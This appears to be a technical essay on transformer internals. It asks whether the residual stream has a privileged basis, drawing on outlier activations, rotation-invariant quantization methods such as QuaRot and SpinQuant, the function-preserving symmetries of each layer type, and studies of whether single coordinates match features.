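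In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tried to remove the need for outliers by splitting the residual stream into two halves, a scratchpad that layers could overwrite and a protected record from which the model made its predictions. An outlier still appeared in the protected half, which Vemula takes as evidence that the model needs it. However, the protected half is a running sum of transformed copies of the scratchpad, and the transformation starts out as the identity. The outlier sat in the same dimension in both halves, so the model may have just copied it from the scratchpad. In the same experiments, normalizing queries and keys reduced the ratio of the largest dimension to the median from 28.3 to 6.8 with little change in perplexity.

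### A needed function on an arbitrary axis

Both views can be true if the model needs a function but not the particular axis where training places it. A transformer may need a constant for attention to fall back on, or a way to rescale its features, and one large, nearly constant direction can provide either. The optimizer experiments suggest why this direction ends up on a coordinate axis, but chance seems to decide which one. McClendon and colleagues compared three Pythia-410m models that differed only in their random seed, and no two shared any of their top three channels at the sink token. If so, gates and learned biases can replace the outliers because they provide the same function.

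The clearest evidence against this reconciliation is the 7-billion-parameter DynamicTanh model. It has no mechanism for one coordinate to rescale the others and no gates to replace that mechanism, yet it predicts text as well as the standard model. OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B also fit this reconciliation poorly, since their last-layer outlier dimensions are large but contribute almost nothing to accuracy. Either these outliers have a function that next-word accuracy doesn't measure, or some outliers are only by-products.

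The choice of axis may not be entirely arbitrary either. RMSNorm has one gain per coordinate, so a model can suppress an outlier on an axis by changing a single number. To suppress one that isn't aligned with an axis, it has to adjust every matrix that multiplies the normalized vector. Separate gains therefore favor outliers that lie on an axis, which would fit the return of outliers when Kaul and colleagues restored those gains under OrthoAdam.

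Models trained without aligned outliers could answer part of the question. Park and colleagues found no massive activations in their models, but a search through single coordinates would miss a large component spread over all coordinates. If the models need such a component, the first token's vector should still be unusually long and point in nearly the same direction for every text. If the vector's length is ordinary, the models have learned to work without the component.

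## What can a rotation that changes nothing tell us about a privileged basis?

The phrase "privileged basis" covers three different claims, so a transformer's residual stream can have a privileged basis in one sense but not in another. Rotating the stream leaves the transformer's output unchanged, which suggests that its axes are arbitrary, but it can also greatly reduce rounding errors, which suggests that they are special.

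### Three senses of "privileged"

Let θ be all of a model's weights and f(θ) the function it computes from text to predictions. Let θQ be the weights after rotating the residual stream by Q and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it.

An architecture's equations privilege certain axes if rotating those axes can change the function in a way that no adjustment of the neighbouring weights can undo. Computational invariance rules this out for the residual stream, because f(θQ) = f(θ) for all weights θ and all rotations Q.

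The statistical claim is about the weights that training produces. Axes are ordinary in this sense if training is as likely to end at θQ as at θ, that is, if p(θQ) = p(θ), where p is the probability of an outcome over random initial weights and data orders. They are privileged if the learned values tend to look different along the original axes than along others.

The functional claim is that the computation depends on its information lying along these particular axes, and would work less well if the same information lay along other directions.

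### Invariance holds before training too

The proof that f(θQ) = f(θ) doesn't depend on the values of the weights. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) makes this explicit by requiring a rule that one could apply before, during or after training. Rotating the stream of a network with random weights leaves its meaningless predictions unchanged, just as rotating Llama 2's stream leaves its predictions unchanged. Reproducing the original output after a rotation therefore confirms that the programmer adjusted the right matrices, but provides no information about what the model learned.

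van Nierop also counts the independent ways to change a model's weights without changing its function. For the smallest GPT-2 the count is 1,473,409, or 1.3% of the parameters. Rotations of the residual stream account for 293,761 of these, and changes of basis inside the attention heads account for the rest.

A finished model's abilities also cannot depend on which axes the residual stream uses, because θ and θQ compute the same function. Training does not appear to need the original axes either, since the models that Elhage and colleagues trained with random rotations between layers reached the same loss as the baseline. Ablations do not contradict this, because an outlier's direction rotates with the rest of the model.

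### What rounding errors add

Bento and Seabra (2026) point out in *GaugeQuant* that rounding does not commute with rotation, because it acts on each coordinate separately. If E(θ) is the loss after quantizing a model with weights θ, and θQ is those weights rotated by Q, then in general E(θQ) differs from E(θ), even though the unrounded models compute the same function.

Suppose the original axes are statistically ordinary. Training is then as likely to produce θQ as θ, so E has the same average for both, and rotating gains nothing on average. This holds for any rotation chosen without looking at the model, including a Hadamard matrix. If rotation consistently helps, the original axes cannot be ordinary.

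We can apply the same reasoning to a single model by rotating it in 100 uniformly random ways, quantizing all 101 versions and comparing their losses. If the original axes were just another random choice, the chance that the unrotated version had the highest loss would be only 1/101.

Park and colleagues' two models, each trained on a trillion tokens, come close to a direct test. At 4 bits, switching from a Hadamard rotation in the FFN alone to QuaRot, which also rotates the residual stream, cut the perplexity of the model trained with Adam by a factor of almost 300. The switch cut perplexity by only about a quarter in the model trained to avoid outliers, whose axes should differ little from other directions. QuaRot also rotates vectors inside the attention heads and normally uses a better weight-rounding method, so the residual rotation may not explain all of either drop.

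Gains from learned rotations are much weaker evidence, because a search for a good basis will usually improve on even an ordinary starting point. Only rotations chosen blindly can test the statistical claim. Bento and Seabra instead learned rotations for the values and the FFN of LLaMA2-7B while fine-tuning it. Perplexity at 16 bits was 4.08 with or without the rotations. After rounding the weights to 4 bits, it was 5.45 with them and 13.22 without.

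A rotation that consistently increases rounding error is also evidence of a privileged basis. For example, Hadamard rotations increase the error with NVFP4, but they would leave it unchanged on average if the original axes were like any others.

Rounding error differs between models that compute the same function. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that such a property belongs to the parameterization and not to the function. They accept that training returns one specific set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model people actually use, but they ask for evidence that the geometry recurs across training runs before anyone generalizes from it. Outliers partly meet this standard, since models trained with Adam have repeatedly developed them along coordinate axes, though in different coordinates each time.

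### What each part of a transformer allows

You can also change the basis in places other than the residual stream. The table lists the changes that preserve the function a Llama-style model computes, if you adjust the neighbouring weights to match. The last column shows how many numbers you can choose freely for each change in LLaMA2-7B.

| Place | Changes that preserve the function | Free choices in LLaMA2-7B |
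|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | One rotation, shared by all layers | 8,386,560 for the whole model |
| Values and attention output | Any invertible matrix within each head | 524,288 per layer |
| Queries and keys, with RoPE | A rotation and a rescaling of each pair of coordinates | 4,096 per layer |
| FFN hidden units | Reordering the units and rescaling each one | 11,008 per layer, plus the order |

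In the residual stream, normalization restricts the choice to rotations, because a general invertible matrix would change the length that RMSNorm divides by. If a model uses LayerNorm and has not been converted to RMSNorm, van Nierop shows that only rotations that leave the all-ones vector unchanged work. *FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko et al., 2025) also rescales the residual vector. Each block normalizes its input, so one can shrink a token's whole residual vector as long as the block outputs added to it shrink by the same factor. Applying this scaling inside one FFN of Llama-3.2-3B reduced the kurtosis of its activations from 2,278 to 544.

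Values allow much more. QuaRot rotates them within each head, but any invertible matrix T would cancel in the same way:

P(XW_V T)(T⁻¹W_O) = P(XW_V)W_O

Here P holds the attention weights. Even the angles between value vectors are therefore arbitrary. When several query heads share one set of values, they must also share T. One can also reorder whole heads, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes.

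Without RoPE, queries and keys would also allow any invertible matrix. But RoPE only rotates pairs of coordinates, and two rotations of the same pair give the same result in either order, so an extra rotation within a pair still cancels out of the score. A reflection does not cancel, because it reverses the direction of RoPE's rotation. Multiplying a pair by a number in the keys and dividing it by the same number in the queries also leaves the score unchanged. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that for nearly all weights, the only other change to the queries and keys that preserves the function is reordering heads. Van Nierop's count of 201 million free choices for the largest LLaMA model ignores RoPE's restriction. Including it lowers the count to about 118 million.

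Bento and Seabra consider rotations within pairs too limited to suppress outliers, while van Breugel and colleagues learn them together with the rescalings. Even these limited transformations can make some measurements unreliable. The keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Doubling the first pair in the keys and halving it in the queries changes no attention score, but the keys become (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, −1, 0), with a similarity of 0.6. Yao and colleagues apply this argument to KeyDiff, which uses the similarity between keys to select tokens to drop from the cache. KeyDiff can therefore drop different tokens in two models that compute the same function.

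The FFN's hidden units, often called neurons, allow the least freedom to change basis without changing the model's output. One can reorder them independently in each layer, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) describes. In a Llama-style FFN, one can also rescale each unit through the up and down projections without changing the gate weights, as SmoothQuant+ does. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) lists this rescaling among the symmetries of such models. These changes affect a unit's index and scale, but each unit keeps its own axis, so the architecture privileges this basis.

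### Why an online rotation proves less

QuaRot and SpinQuant also rotate the input to the down projection, and the unrounded output again stays the same. They apply this rotation after the nonlinear function has acted in the original axes, and the down projection's weights undo it in the same linear step, before anything else can depend on it. The unchanged output therefore does not show that the axes of the hidden units are arbitrary.

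The same trick works on any vector, however meaningful its coordinates are. For example, each coordinate of a language model's final output is the score of one token. Multiplying the vector of scores by a Hadamard matrix and then by its inverse leaves the predictions unchanged, even though it matters which coordinate belongs to which token.

A real test of the hidden units' axes would rotate the vectors before the nonlinear step and compensate for the rotation afterwards. The nonlinear function prevents this, and so does the coordinate-by-coordinate product of the gate and up projections, as Bento and Seabra point out. For example, the product of the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) is (1, −1), which the 2 by 2 Hadamard matrix turns into (0, 1.41). Rotating both vectors first gives (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), whose product is (0, 0), and no later matrix can recover the original product from that.

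Recent methods still face this limit. *LIRQuant* (2026) keeps the whole residual stream rotated by fusing the rotation into the weights, but it still has to rotate the activations at run time after the FFN's nonlinear function.

The large accuracy gain from SpinQuant's online rotations still shows that values at this point are unusually uneven along the original axes. The architecture alone could explain this unevenness, but it can't explain the outliers in the residual stream, which is why those were a puzzle.

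### Objections

RMSNorm learns a separate gain for each coordinate. These gains seem to give the residual stream an architecturally privileged basis, but they can be folded into the next matrices, as *QuaRot* does. The folded model has the same architecture, with every gain equal to 1, and the gains no longer prevent a rotation. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists the gains, along with a frozen output matrix, among the things that cannot absorb a rotation, which is true of the gains only if they have not been folded.

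The gains matter during training. The return of outliers in Kaul and colleagues' experiment suggests that the gains can make p(θQ) differ from p(θ), even though f(θQ) equals f(θ). Folding the gains requires a linear layer to fold them into, but some models normalize queries and keys just before RoPE, where no weight matrix follows. Van Breugel and colleagues note that separate gains at that point rule out even the rotations within pairs.

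A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that a basis is ordinary, because kurtosis depends only on the sizes of values. Rounding error has the same limitation. A large gain from rotation is therefore evidence of a privileged basis, but a basis can be privileged even if rotation brings no gain. Finding subtler forms of privilege requires examining what the coordinates respond to.

A trained model can be rotated without changing the function it computes, although some writers say it cannot be rotated at all. When Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model, its loss barely changed. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) makes the milder claim that training breaks the stream's rotational symmetry. This is true of p, because training with Adam makes some orientations of the weights far more likely than others, but not of f, because every orientation still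 computes the same function. A rotation does damage the model if someone forgets to fold the gains, rotates the activations without the weights, or leaves the output matrix unchanged.

Guda also applies the term "privileged" to the direction in the output matrix that belongs to the token the model is about to predict. If h is the final vector and u is this direction, the token's score is huᵀ. Rotating the model by Q turns this into (hQ)(uQ)ᵀ, which is the same number. The direction is special because of its role in computing the score, which is the same in any coordinate system. Guda's findings, which come from 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, therefore don't depend on any claim about coordinate axes.

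### Reading single coordinates as features

Researchers who study the internals of language models often look for features, meaning properties of the text that the model represents. If the residual axes were no different from other directions, a single coordinate would be no more likely to match a feature than a random direction. Outliers show that activations are unusually large along some axes, but this doesn't imply that those axes are more likely to match features.

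de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested meaning directly in 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They ran two models on the same 627 sentences. For each coordinate of one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other on some of the sentences, then measured the correlation on the rest. They repeated this after randomly rotating the axes.

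The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. This small difference appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes also matched brain scans of people reading the sentences slightly better, with correlations of 0.065 and 0.071 in two experiments, compared with 0.054 and 0.052 after rotation. For linguistic features such as grammatical correctness and the pleasantness of a word, the original axes had an average advantage of between 0.018 and 0.054.

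In every comparison, a rotation fitted to the target did better than the original axes, usually by a wide margin. This is why de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". A correlation of 0.27 also means a coordinate accounts for only about 7% of the variation in its best match.

Outliers could explain part of the small advantage. A random rotation mixes the channels that vary most into every new coordinate, so the rotated coordinates resemble each other more, leaving fewer distinct candidates to match. Scaling all channels to the same variance before rotating would remove this effect. De Varda and colleagues did leave out the first token of each sentence because its extremely large activations had inflated their results.

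The original axes' advantage grows during training, as the statistical account predicts. de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed in random seed and data order, at five sizes. The average advantage rose from a statistically insignificant 0.003 with random initial weights to 0.014 by the end of training.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that independently trained models use bases that differ by a uniformly random rotation. The experiments used nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. They also used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break activations down into features. An autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than guessing their average would. After McCann fitted a single rotation R between the two models, the autoencoder worked almost as well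 on the second model as on the first.

This shows that the two models hold similar information in different coordinates, but not that their axes are unrelated. McCann checked whether R was uniformly random by measuring its distance from the identity matrix, √(Σ(R − I)_ij²), which came within 0.1% of the expected √(2d), or 32 for d = 512. But a matrix that only reorders the coordinates at random and flips some signs is typically just as far from the identity. McCann also tested how evenly R's eigenvalues are spread, but the eigenvalues of such a matrix are spread almost as evenly. Neither test can distinguish models with unrelated axes from models that share axes in a different order. De Varda and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for the best match for each coordinate.

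Even if some axes recur across models, their index numbers are arbitrary. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) reordered the coordinates of TinyLlama-1.1B and flipped some of their signs, changes that Adam treats as equivalent. It then tested steering, which adds a direction to the activations to change behavior such as refusing requests. When the direction was transformed to match, its effects stayed the same to within 0.00003, but the index numbers of its ten largest coordinates were almost all different. A finding such as "coordinate 1415 is large" therefore applies to one set of trained weights, while a direction can be used in an equivalent model if it is transformed too.

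The architecture gives a reason to study single axes in the FFN's hidden units, though de Varda and colleagues stress that a privileged axis can still respond to several unrelated things. The size of a unit's activation can also mislead, because multiplying the unit's up-projection weights by 10 and dividing its down-projection weights by 10 makes the activation ten times as large without changing the model's output. Multiplying the activation by the length of the unit's row in the down projection gives a measure that this rescaling doesn't affect. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows a similar problem in attention. Scaling a head's queries up and its keys down by the same factor also rescales their gradients, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change even though the model computes the same function.
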